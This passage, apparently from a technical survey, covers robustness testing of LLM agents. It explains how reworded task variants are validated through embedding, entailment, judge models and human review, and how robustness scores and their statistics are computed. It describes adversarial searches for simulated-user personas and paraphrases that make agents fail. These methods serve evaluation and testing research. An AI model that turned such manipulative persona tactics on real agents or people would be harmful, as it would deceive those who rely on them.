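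The sample behind the 94.7% included variants that did not fool a classifier, so the share of valid variants among the failures could be much lower. In the best configuration, only about 6% of accepted variants fooled a classifier. If about 5% of accepted variants are invalid, and classifiers change their answer on half of those, invalid variants would make up nearly half of the reported failures. This estimate is rough because the 5% comes from all the configurations together, but it shows why testers should check the failures separately.

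The filter was also lenient, accepting a variant if the model gave at least an 8% probability that each text followed from the other. Chen and Besenk chose this threshold partly by looking at how many failures it would keep. One of their printed examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and it passed easily with a score of 65%. Asking the generator to check its own rewrites doesn't reliably catch such cases, because a model that wrongly treats a rewrite as faithful when writing it is likely to make the same mistake when checking it.

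Testers can check an agent task by running it as well as by examining its text. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generates new base tasks for agents and screens each one by running an agent that has the full list of correct tool calls. If this agent fails, the task is probably flawed, and a language model tries to repair it using the error message. An agent without the list might fail a valid task because it was hard. After screening, the method develops the tasks into adversarial variants, for example by having the user control the flow of information to test the agent's patience.

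This catches broken databases and impossible actions, but it can miss lost information. If a variant of Mei Davis's request left out her preference for the larger saving, and the user simulator had lost it too, an agent with the list would still return the bottle and pass. *A Matter of TASTE* also has a language model compare the task instructions with the policy, but that might not reveal the missing preference either.

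The most careful search for variants that make agents fail is TIPER, which Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*. It keeps the task unchanged and searches for a persona, a general description of how the simulated user behaves. A persona might have the user give one detail at a time and ignore questions until the agent repeats them. It can't mention particular orders or dates, so the same persona can be used for every task in a domain.

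The objective resembles that of AgentNoiseBench but counts failures differently. Let p₀ be the benchmark's default persona and Jᵢ(p) the agent's average score on task i with persona p, using only conversations in which the simulated user kept to the goal, facts and constraints of the task. The search looks for the persona with the largest average loss over N tasks:

R(p) = (1/N) Σᵢ [Jᵢ(p₀) − Jᵢ(p)], subject to ρ(p) ≥ 1 − ε

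Here ρ(p) is the share of conversations that kept to the task, and ε is the largest share of invalid conversations that the tester will tolerate. A conversation in which the simulated customer gives the wrong order number doesn't count in the persona's favor.

A language model reads transcripts of the agent's conversations with a simulated user who has one persona, then writes a new persona to exploit a weakness it noticed. Text checks reject personas that are unclear, tied to one task or too similar to earlier ones. The new persona must then lower the agent's score on a small batch of tasks. If it does, the agent runs on a second set of tasks, and a judge model checks the failed conversations. The search drops the persona if too many of those failures involve a mistake by the simulated user. Otherwise it compares the persona with the ones it already has, and discards any persona if another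 lowers the agent's score at least as much on every task and more on at least one. This keeps personas that expose different weaknesses. Finally, the researchers pick the persona that gives the agent the lowest average score and run it three times per task on a third set of tasks not used in the search, which guards against picking a persona that succeeded by luck.

With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the success rate fell in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points. On τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench, it fell from 78.4% to 71.6% on the retail tasks and from 81.5% to 56.2% on the telecom tasks. At most 2.5% of the failed conversations contained a serious error by the simulated user, compared with up to 21.4% for other methods. Xie and colleagues also audited 872 conversations from τ-Trait, an earlier benchmark that varies the user's traits without searching for variants that make the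 agent fail, and found serious simulator errors in 28% of them.

The judges were language models, so the 2.5% may be too low. But even a true share of 10% would account for only about 4 of the 25 points lost on the telecom tasks, so most of that loss looks genuine.

TIPER's results are less suited to ranking agents because the researchers ran a separate search for each one. The loss on maths tasks ranged from 0.8 points for GLM-5.2 to 33.7 for GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 may be much more robust, or its search may have failed to find a persona that makes it fail. AgentNoiseBench avoids this problem by using the same frozen prompt for every agent, but it may miss weaknesses that o3 doesn't share. A tester with enough budget could run every agent against all the personas found in the separate searches, so that no agent benefits from an unlucky search.

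## How variants are checked for meaning

Any large set of variants will contain some that ask for something different from their originals, and the tester has to find these before blaming the agent. Counting shared words doesn't work, as Wahle (2025) shows in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but share no words, while deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning. Testers therefore use checks meant to compare meanings, but every one of them misses some changes in meaning.

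### How many reported failures are false alarms

Cho and colleagues counted false alarms in a large study. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them, including paraphrasing, misspelling a word, adding an irrelevant sentence and inserting a negation. They applied these to 1,000 inputs from each of four datasets and tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an older open model. They ran 561,267 tests in total. They used ordinary code to make the simpler changes and Hermes 2 to make the harder ones.

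The outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes 2, and it ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. Because the datasets had answer keys, the researchers could also check whether the original answers were right. In about 27% of tests the original answer was wrong but the relation still held, probably because the model made a similar mistake on the variant. In about 11% the original answer was right but the relation failed, so a tester who marked only the original answers would have missed these failures.

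Three of the authors then examined 967 violations by hand (the paper's introduction says 937), drawn three at random from almost every combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% to be genuine faults and the rest false alarms. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms varied from 0% to 70% by relation and task.

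If 62% of all the violations were genuine, the models failed about 11% of the tests rather than 18%. But the sample gave each combination equal weight, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed often. The share among all violations could therefore be higher or lower than 62%.

| Cause of the false alarm | Example or frequency |
|---|---|
| The variant changed too much | "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?" |
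| The variant changed too little | An edit that should have altered the answer left the meaning as it was |
| The comparison missed that two answers agree | "Unknown" and another way of saying so (31% of false alarms in question answering) |
| Several answers are right | Charles II as the "son" or the "successor" of Charles I (24% of false alarms in naming relations) |
| The relation makes no sense for this input | One case |

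Faulty variants were the most common cause. When told to misspell a word, Hermes 2 wrote "apitpul", and "unknown" is a reasonable reply to a question about the apitpul of Chile. The researchers had checked Hermes 2's edits only informally. A newer generator would probably make fewer such mistakes.

Next, they ran all 99,099 failing tests nine more times. Of these, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% failed in at least six. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, although 38% failed in half the runs or fewer.

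Among the violations reviewed by hand, 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty variant occurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine faults. Rerunning a test gets rid of flukes and many errors in comparing outputs, but it can make these false alarms look more dependable than genuine faults, because the variant is equally faulty in every run.

### Embedding similarity

The cheapest automatic check uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts about similar things get similar lists. If the original has embedding u and the variant has embedding v, their cosine similarity is:

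cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The tester accepts the variant if the cosine is at least a threshold τ.

This check catches texts that are no longer about the original subject. For example, if the generator refuses to rewrite Mei Davis's message and returns an apology, the apology will score low on similarity to the original request about a bottle and an office chair.

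Similarity scores based on text embeddings are bad at catching small edits that reverse the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that funding may be available for grants to Fulbright scholars. Changing it to "may not be available" produces a sentence that scores 0.98 for similarity with the original. That is higher than the 0.96 for two versions that both say funding may be available and differ in only two words. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that similarity scores mostly reflect topic, and "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are both about the colour of a horse.

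Besides negation, *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) includes edits that attach a description to the wrong thing or swap who does what to whom. A variant in which Mei Davis exchanges the bottle and returns the chair would contain nearly all the right words but have the wrong meaning.

Embeddings respond to negation, but changes in wording can affect them more. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) audits agent systems that use a cosine threshold to decide whether two decisions agree. People usually reverse a decision by adding a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. On average, a decision and its reversal shared about 72% of their words, compared with 6% for a decision and a faithful restatement. Restating moved the embedding further than reversing did in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When the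 audit matched word overlap, reversing moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons.

Reversing the meaning did change the embeddings, but ordinary rewording changed them much more. This makes the threshold hard to set, because raising it to exclude reversals will first exclude good paraphrases with very different wording.

A high average similarity is therefore weak evidence that a set of variants preserves meaning. Romanou and colleagues report an average of 0.962 between their originals and the variants that were not paraphrases, and they take this as evidence that meaning was preserved. They used a different embedding model from the one in the Fulbright example, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a set full of stray negations might well score about as high. One precaution is to tell the generator to avoid negations when paraphrasing, as *On Robustness and Reliability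 of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* does.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model estimates the probability P that one statement follows from another. Two paraphrases should each follow from the other, so the tester accepts a variant x′ of an original x only if:

min(P(x ⇒ x′), P(x′ ⇒ x)) ≥ τ

Suppose a paraphrase of Mei Davis's request leaves out "cheapest" and only asks to swap the bed and the chair. The paraphrase follows from the original, because someone who wants the cheapest replacement wants a replacement, but the original does not follow from the paraphrase. A check in one direction could therefore accept the paraphrase, while a check in both directions should reject it. Entailment checks also catch the inserted "not", since neither Fulbright sentence follows from the other.

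The check can be too strict for agents, because they can look things up. "My chihuahua is sick" implies "My dog is sick", but strictly speaking, the reverse isn't true. Wahle points out that in many settings the two are nearly equivalent, because the context makes clear which dog is meant. Similarly, an agent can tell from the order record which chair Mei Davis means by "the chair" in her request.

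Noisy variants also fail the two-way entailment check, so for those the tester can require only that the original follow from the variant. This weaker check ensures that the variant keeps everything in the original, but it allows additions, including new constraints.

Most entailment models are designed to compare statements, so "Cancel my order" first has to become "The customer wants to cancel the order". The models also make mistakes. For example, Chen and Besenk's filter accepted the phrase "fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". A model that has learned where the Eiffel Tower is may also accept "Paris" in place of a description from which the agent was supposed to work out the city.

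### Comparing extracted constraints

The tester can also extract the same fields from both texts and compare the results. For Mei Davis, the fields might be the item to return, the items to exchange, the rule about price, which of the two options she prefers, how firmly she prefers it, and the amounts she wants to hear. A language model fills in the fields, and ordinary code can compare the names and numbers.

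This would catch the flight request in which a preferred departure time became a requirement, as long as a field records how firm the preference is. It misses changes to anything that has no field. For example, a variant that tells the agent that the return saves more would pass unless the tester has added a field for facts that the customer volunteers.

Models sometimes make mistakes when they sort text into fields. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort the text of bug reports and feature requests into fields such as the observed failure and the desired behaviour. This was for *RealSWE*, which tests coding agents on requests written the way real users write them. Two annotators agreed on final scores for 372 fields. They judged 347 entirely right and 20 partly right. In the other 5, all or nearly all the text belonged elsewhere.

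Because of such errors, a variant should be reviewed rather than automatically discarded when the two lists don't match. The model should also process only one text at a time. If it has both, it may fill a gap in the variant with information from the original.

### Running a reference solution

For agent tasks, testers can check a variant without judging its language by replaying a reference solution, which is a sequence of tool calls and messages that completes the task correctly. They replay it in the variant's environment and run the grader on the result. For example, if the rewrite removed an item number needed for a return from the order record, the return fails, and the testers learn that the variant is broken before any agent tries it.

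The replay ignores the customer's message, so it would succeed even if the message were blank. Coding benchmarks have the same problem, because the correct patch passes the unit tests regardless of the request's wording. But if those tests call a function by a name that rewriting has removed from the request, an agent can only guess the name. When the benchmark provides function signatures, Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by giving them to agents in a separate, unaltered document.

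To check whether a variant contains enough information to solve the task, the tester can give a capable agent only the variant. A success shows that it does, barring a lucky guess. Repeated failures are ambiguous, because the variant may lack information or the task may just be hard.

For a variant that should change the result, the tester can also replay the old solution, which has to fail.

### What judge models catch and miss

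A judge model reads the original and the variant, usually with a set of scoring rules, and judges whether they have the same meaning. It can apply criteria that are hard to express as a formula. Kim and colleagues' rules check whether any information, including code and error messages, has been added, lost or altered. They separately check whether the scope, the causes, the strength of the requirements and the goal are unchanged.

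Romanou and colleagues used two judges for different kinds of variant, and their results are easy to mix up. GPT-5 checked 2,400 variants with typing errors, deleted function words, merged words or split words. It flagged five as having lost crucial information, so the published figure is 99.8% sound. Deleting a small word such as "of" or "to" could sometimes leave the relation between two quantities unclear.

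Three experts labelled a smaller sample of 840 variants, 35 for each combination of benchmark and type of edit. They agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.8%. The experts and GPT-5 disagreed on about 50 variants, but GPT-5 rejected only five in the whole study, so nearly all the disagreements must be variants that GPT-5 accepted and the experts rejected. This would put the share of damaged variants at about 5%, which is substantial when such edits typically lower accuracy by less than ten points.

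The 99.8% figure does not cover the paraphrases, which GPT-4o both wrote and judged. On a five-point scale, its score matched the rounded average of three experts' scores 83% of the time. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and penalises large disagreements more, was 0.678 out of 1. The rank correlation was only 0.447, so GPT-4o was not very good at telling better paraphrases from worse ones, though about 98% of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5, so their scores varied little.

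The researchers also included some deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to keep the experts using the whole scale. If GPT-4o scored these too, they would have raised kappa, because it is easy to agree that an obviously bad paraphrase is bad. Subtle changes are harder to notice, and these figures can't show whether GPT-4o notices one that it has just made itself.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to check rewordings written by GPT-5.4, a different model from the same developer. They compared its verdicts on 100 rewordings with those of two annotators, and report an accuracy of 0.99 and a macro-F1 of 0.75. F1 combines precision (the share of items the judge puts in a class that belong there) with recall (the share of items belonging to the class that the judge finds). Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a class with one member counts as much as a class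 with 99. The table shows the verdicts on whether a rewording kept all the information.

| | Judge: fully kept | Judge: slightly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators: fully kept | 98 | 1 |
| Annotators: slightly changed | 1 | 0 |

In the first of two sets of results, the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, was right 98 times out of 100. It missed the only imperfect rewording and objected to a sound one, so its F1 for imperfect rewordings is 0 and its macro-F1 is about 0.49. A judge that approved every rewording would have been right 99 times. The second set, on whether the meaning and intent had survived, also had one imperfect rewording. The judge found it and scored 1 on both accuracy and macro-F1. Averaging the two sets gives the published accuracy of 0.99 and macro-F1 of 0.75.

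The 0.75 figure therefore depends on one imperfect rewording for each criterion. The judge was meant to exclude only rewordings that seriously altered the meaning, and the sample contained none. The judge excluded none of the 403 candidates for this reason. There may have been none to exclude, but the comparison can't show that the judge would have detected one.

The annotators found the task less clear-cut than the table suggests. Judging separately, they agreed on 95% of rewordings for information and 94% for meaning, so they first disagreed about five or six and then settled on one.

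When invalid variants are rare, a judge can be highly accurate and still miss them all. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 variants are invalid, and the agent fails on 140. A judge that accepts every variant is 95% accurate, yet 45 of the 140 failures are false alarms. A tester therefore needs to know how many of the invalid variants the judge catches. The simplest way to find out is to add variants known to be invalid and count how many the judge rejects.

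*SPARTA* tested judges on much harder material, 310 hand-labelled pairs of instructions for image-analysis models. Many came from methods that search for damaging paraphrases. The researchers describe three problems. Common definitions of a paraphrase, such as "alternative expressions of the same meaning", are too broad for a judge to apply reliably. Judges also overlook changes in capital letters and final punctuation. Finally, they accept paraphrases that describe something too indirectly to identify it. For example, one search turned "the sauce" into "the component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish", spread over the plate "in a somewhat fluid form", which could equally describe oil or dressing.

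In the table, precision is the share of accepted paraphrases that were valid, and recall is the share of valid paraphrases that the judge accepted.

| Judge | Prompt | Extra filters | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Short | No | 48.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Scale and ten examples | No | 53.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Scale and ten examples | Yes | 67.1% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Short | No | 63.4% | 64.0% |
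| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Short | Yes | 79.8% | 60.4% |

More than half of the variants Qwen3 accepted with the short prompt were invalid. A better prompt helped a little, but adding two filters helped more. One rejected changes in capitals or final punctuation, and the other rejected pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.825. Embedding similarity is therefore somewhat useful for catching riddles, which stray far from the original wording, though it is poor at detecting negation.

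The researchers adopted Qwen3 with the better prompt and both filters, which had the best balance of precision and recall. A third of the paraphrases it accepted were still invalid. That share should be lower for ordinary rewordings, because the researchers deliberately included many overlong paraphrases in the sample and counted a missing full stop as an error. But they chose the 0.825 threshold using the same 310 pairs, so the filter may work less well on new pairs.

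### Asking people

Human raters' answers depend on how the tester words the question. A rater asked whether "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are similar can reasonably say yes. The tester should instead ask whether the sentences mean the same thing.

*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about machine translation. If nobody checks that the input kept its meaning, replacing "he's very adversarial" with "he's very friendly" counts as a successful attack, because the translation changes completely. The paper proposes a six-level scale for rating similarity of meaning, which the last column below applies to agents.

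| Score | The two sentences | Use in an agent test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mean completely different things, or one is meaningless | Reject |
| 1 | Share a topic but differ in meaning | Reject |
| 2 | Differ in some key information | Reject |
| 3 | Share the key information but differ in details | Examine, since the detail may be the number of bags |
| 4 | Mean essentially the same, with some unnatural expressions | Accept |
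| 5 | Mean essentially the same, and both are well formed | Accept |

The question to raters still contains the word "similarity", but each score has its own description, so raters have less to interpret. Score 4 allows for typing errors and the English of non-native speakers.

Michel and colleagues also suggest a way to count imperfect variants instead of discarding them. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered inputs, and d the relative loss in translation quality, both between 0 and 1. An attack succeeds if s + d > 1, which means that the output lost more in quality than the input lost in similarity. This works for translation, where quality is a matter of degree, but it works poorly for agents, because changing one word of a request can rightly change the whole result.

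For agents, it is more direct to ask whether a correct result for the original would also be correct for the variant. Romanou and colleagues asked a similar question of their experts, who first decided whether the stored answer was still correct and then classified the error. Raters of agent tasks also need to see the policy and the relevant records, or they can't tell whether a phrase like "the chair" is ambiguous.

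People read for the intended meaning, so they may overlook a mistyped order number in a variant. Replaying a reference solution won't reveal it either, because the replay already contains the correct number. The tester has to use code to compare the numbers in the variant with those in the original.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to run the cheap and exact checks first and save people's time for what remains.

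1. Use code to reject empty replies, refusals, and variants in which an order number, amount or date has changed by accident.
2. Replay the reference solution. For variants that should change the result, replay the old solution as well and confirm that it fails.
3. Compare the extracted constraints, and check paraphrases for entailment in both directions. Use embedding similarity only to flag texts that have strayed far from the original.
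4. Give the remaining variants to a judge model from a different developer than the generator's. Measure it first on planted variants with subtle faults, such as a missing "cheapest" or a preference turned into a requirement. After a search, use a judge that played no part in it.
5. Have people read a random sample of the accepted variants, then freeze the set before testing any agent.
6. After the runs, have people review the variants on which agents failed, together with an equal number on which they succeeded.

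The final review should be blind. Reviewers should see the original, the variant and the records, in mixed order, but not whether the agent passed. A reviewer who knows that the agent failed may look harder for a reason to excuse it or to blame it.

Reviewing only the failures would bias the result even if the reviewers were fair. A variant that mentions Paris is also invalid, but agents succeed on it. If the tester removes invalid variants only when agents fail on them, the agents' scores can only go up.

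The review also allows a correction. Let F and S be the numbers of failures and successes, and let f and s be the shares of each that reviewers found invalid. Then:

corrected failure rate = F(1 − f) / (F(1 − f) + S(1 − s))

In the example with 1,000 variants, reviewers would find about 32% of the 140 failures invalid, but only about 0.6% of the 860 successes. Correcting for these invalid variants lowers the failure rate from 14% to 10%, which is the agent's true rate on valid variants. A sample of 140 successes would contain about one invalid variant, so the estimate of s is rough, but here being off by one or two variants hardly affects the result.

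When comparing several agents, the tester has to remove any invalid variant from every agent's results, including the results of agents that passed it.

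## How robustness is computed from the results

After the runs, the tester has a list of passes and failures on the original inputs and their rewritten variants. The tester can compute a robustness score from this list in several ways, but some make an agent look sensitive to wording when it isn't.

### A paired example

Suppose a tester takes 50 customer-service tasks like Mei Davis's, has a generator write one paraphrase of each, and runs the agent once on every original and every paraphrase. The design is paired because each task produces one result on the original and one on the paraphrase.

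| | Paraphrase passed | Paraphrase failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passed | 27 | 8 | 35 |
| Original failed | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The tester can calculate all the common figures from these counts.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | 70% − 60% | 10 points |
| Relative drop | 10 / 70 | 14.3% |
| Flip rate | (8 + 3) / 50 | 22% |
| Capped ratio | min(60 / 70, 1) | 0.86 |
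| Worst result over k variants | Share of tasks on which the agent passes all k | 60%, as k = 1 |

The drop in accuracy subtracts the three gains from the eight losses, while the flip rate adds them. If the paraphrases had made the agent fail eight tasks it had passed and pass eight it had failed, the drop would be zero and the flip rate 32%. A shop using the agent would want to know both figures, because its customers could get different results for the same request.

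The split of eight to three could also be luck. If paraphrasing made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and 11 tosses of a fair coin split at least this unevenly about 23% of the time. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026), a study of reworded mathematical statements, uses McNemar's test for such pairs. The test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c are the two flip counts. Here it is 25 / 11, or about 2.3, well below the conventional threshold of 3.84. The ten-point drop on 50 tasks is therefore weak evidence that paraphrasing made a difference.

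The evidence for a drop would be even weaker if each paraphrase weren't paired with its original. With pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −3 to 23 points. Treating the originals and paraphrases as two unrelated sets of tasks would widen it to −9 to 29, because some of the difference might then come from one set being harder.

Repeating the runs narrows the interval further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. To be reliably distinguishable, the models must differ by 11 points without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by only 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated runs. The same calculation applies to one agent tested on two wordings.

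### The bias of the capped ratio

The Princeton prompt-robustness score is an agent's accuracy on paraphrased prompts divided by its accuracy on the original prompts, capped at 1. The cap is reasonable if robustness means not losing accuracy, since an agent that does better on paraphrases has lost nothing. But it also means that random variation in the paraphrase results can lower the score but can't raise it above 1.

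Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, however the request is worded. It runs once on each original and once on each paraphrase, and all runs are independent. In each set it solves 35 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 3.2. If it happens to solve 38 originals and 33 paraphrases, the ratio is 0.87. If it solves 33 originals and 38 paraphrases, which is equally likely, the ratio is 1.15, which the cap reduces to 1. Because the cap lowers ratios above 1 but doesn't raise those below 1, the capped ratio averages about 0.95 over all possible outcomes, compared with about 1.01 without the cap.

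The table gives the average for other agents that are equally indifferent to wording.

| Chance of solving each task | Number of tasks | Average capped ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 50 | 0.97 |
| 70% | 165 | 0.97 |
| 70% | 500 | 0.98 |

With 50 tasks, the strongest of these agents scores 0.97 and the weakest 0.90, although wording affects neither. This difference comes only from how the score is calculated, so a tester who plotted such scores against accuracy could wrongly conclude that more capable agents are more robust.

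The size of the bias depends on how much the agent varies between runs. An agent that always solves the same 35 tasks and never solves the other 15 scores exactly 1, with no bias. Running each text ten times reduces the bias about as much as having ten times as many tasks. The tester can also report the drop with its sign, which has no such bias, or calculate the same capped ratio for two batches of runs on the originals. If that ratio is also 0.95, a score of 0.95 on the variants is not evidence that the rewriting hurt the agent's performance.

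### Reruns as a control

If an agent solves a task with probability p, two independent runs on the same text have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 42% when p is 0.7. The 22% flip rate in the example could therefore come entirely from chance.

*AgentLens* (2026) evaluates coding agents on 32 combinations of a scenario and a simulated user. It ran GLM-5.1 five times in the same configuration. The agent reached a correct final state in all five runs on 15 combinations, in some runs on 16, and in none on the remaining one. These counts imply that any two runs would, on average, have different outcomes on 20% to 30% of the combinations. Yet the overall quality score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100.

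By contrast, when GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each in *cua-speedrun* (2026), it fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. On average, two of its runs would differ on fewer than one task. Eleven flips on paraphrases would therefore be strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra is sensitive to paraphrasing, but no evidence that GLM-5.1 is.

The tester should rerun the variants as well as the originals. Let p be the agent's chance of success on the original and q its chance on the variant. Original and variant disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Reruns of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and reruns of the variant with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates leaves:

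p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The excess is zero only if the wording makes no difference. Suppose the agent solves a task 90% of the time as written and 60% of the time when reworded. The original and the variant then disagree 42% of the time, while reruns of the same wording disagree 33% of the time on average. The excess is 9 percentage points, or 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 gap between the two success rates. Subtracting only the original's rerun rate can give a wrong result, even a negative one when the variant is more reliable than the original.

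On each task, the excess flip rate is the square of the change in accuracy, so a 10-point change on every task produces only one extra flip per hundred. The drop in accuracy is better for detecting a small effect that goes the same way on most tasks, while the excess flip rate is better for detecting large effects that cancel out across tasks.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score a robot's progress from images and an instruction. To measure how much the scores vary when the wording stays the same, the researchers sent the same 300 inputs to each model ten times. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.09 across these repeated calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction, so most of the variation came from the wording.

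Thomas and Thomas also used repeated runs to separate systematic flips from chance ones. The models they tested judged whether a mathematical statement was true. For each paraphrase of a theorem that the model recognised in its original form, they drew eight answers and called a flip systematic if at most a quarter were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a systematic flip on 35.4% of these theorems and a flip of either kind on 37.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%. Most theorems with any flip therefore had a systematic one. But these models answered in a single word, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps, and each step can change what it does next.

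Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' results vary between runs, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. An agent's accuracy differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then led to different solutions.

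*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs, and halving the gain to 1 point quadruples that to about 36. A tester looking for a small drop on paraphrases needs a similar number of runs, and most agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises testers to measure the spread between runs and disregard any smaller difference. This rule is safe for one or two runs, but an average over many runs can reveal a difference smaller than the spread between single runs.

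### Several variants of one task

With five paraphrases for each of 50 tasks, the tester has 250 results on variants. These results are not independent, partly because all five paraphrases of a task are compared with the same original. If the agent fails the original by bad luck but passes the paraphrases, all five look like improvements.

If the tester runs each original once and each of its five paraphrases once, the average difference for the agent with a 70% chance on every task is only as precise as it would be with about 83 independent pairs. Running each original five times instead of once removes this problem.

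Failures also cluster by task. An agent that misunderstands the rule about one return or exchange per order is likely to fail several paraphrases of Mei Davis's request. The tester should therefore average the results within each task and calculate the uncertainty from those averages. *Scientific Agents* (2026) does this when comparing two system prompts on 60 biology problems. It averages the paired differences for each problem over three runs, so each problem counts as one observation. It then repeatedly draws 60 problems at random, with replacement, to see how much the overall result varies.

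Clustering and chance both make the worst result over k variants harder to interpret. An agent can fail at least one variant by bad luck alone. If the results are independent and the agent solves each variant with probability p, it passes all k with probability pᵏ, which is only 17% when p is 0.7 and k is five. The worst result over five variants should therefore be compared with the worst result over five reruns of the same input.

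Thomas and Thomas found that this arithmetic explained most of a result that had seemed striking. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 86.0% of statements correctly and DeepSeek V3 96.4%, a gap of about 10 points. But Haiku got every version right for only 50% of the theorems, and DeepSeek for 82%, a gap of 32 points. When they shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among all the statements, accuracy alone produced a spread of 40 points between models. The real spread was smaller because failures clustered within theorems.

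To remove this effect, they compared only the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. At least one valid paraphrase flipped the answer for 4.7% of these with DeepSeek and 41.9% with Haiku, so a large difference remained. An agent tester can use the same measure, but only after running each original task several times. Some of the tasks that an agent passed once will be lucky passes, which it is more likely to fail on a second attempt, reworded or not.

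The choice of variants also affects which agent looks more robust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the statements in which a comparison was written the other way round, such as 0 ≤ √x for √x ≥ 0, while GPT-4o failed none. When a paraphrase spelled out a definition, GPT-4o failed 10% and Sonnet 6% to 8%. The samples were small, but at these rates GPT-4o would look more robust in a test made mostly of reversed comparisons, and Sonnet in one made mostly of definitions. Reporting a failure rate for each type of variant keeps the results from depending on how many of each type the test includes.

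Some studies report the drop from the most damaging type of edit instead of the average. Romanou and colleagues take the largest drop within each group of edits. For Claude Opus 4.5, six kinds of word-level edit lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 6.5 points, so the published figure for the group is 6.5, while the average is 3.2. Both measures are legitimate, but a group with more kinds of edit has more chances to include a damaging one, so the largest drops are not strictly comparable across groups.

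### Splitting the variance

Another approach asks how much of the variation in an agent's results comes from some tasks being harder and how much from the wording. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings on which the agent solves task i, and p̄ the average over all tasks. Each result is 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, so the total variance is p̄(1 − p̄). Adding and subtracting the average of pᵢ² splits it in two:

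p̄(1 − p̄) = [average of pᵢ² − p̄²] + [average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

The first bracket is the variance of pᵢ between tasks, which reflects differences in difficulty. The second is the average variance within a task, which Romanou and colleagues attribute to wording. To calculate their brittleness score, they add up each part across benchmarks, then divide the wording sum by the total of both.

Suppose an agent solves five of ten tasks in every wording, three in half of the wordings and two in none. Then the mean success rate p̄ is 0.65 and the total variance is 0.2275. The within-task part is 3 × 0.25 / 10, or 0.075, and the remaining 0.1525 comes from differences in task difficulty. The brittleness score is 0.075 / 0.2275, or about 33%.

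The within-task part is closely related to an older measure, paraphrastic consistency, which *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) defines as the probability that a model's prediction stays consistent across wordings of the same problem. If consistency means being right on two wordings or wrong on both, this probability equals one minus twice the within-task variance, or 0.85 in the example.

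The split above leaves out variation between runs. Let qᵢⱼ be the agent's chance of solving task i in wording j. The variance within a task then has two parts of its own:

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = [variance of qᵢⱼ over wordings] + [average of qᵢⱼ(1 − qᵢⱼ) over wordings]

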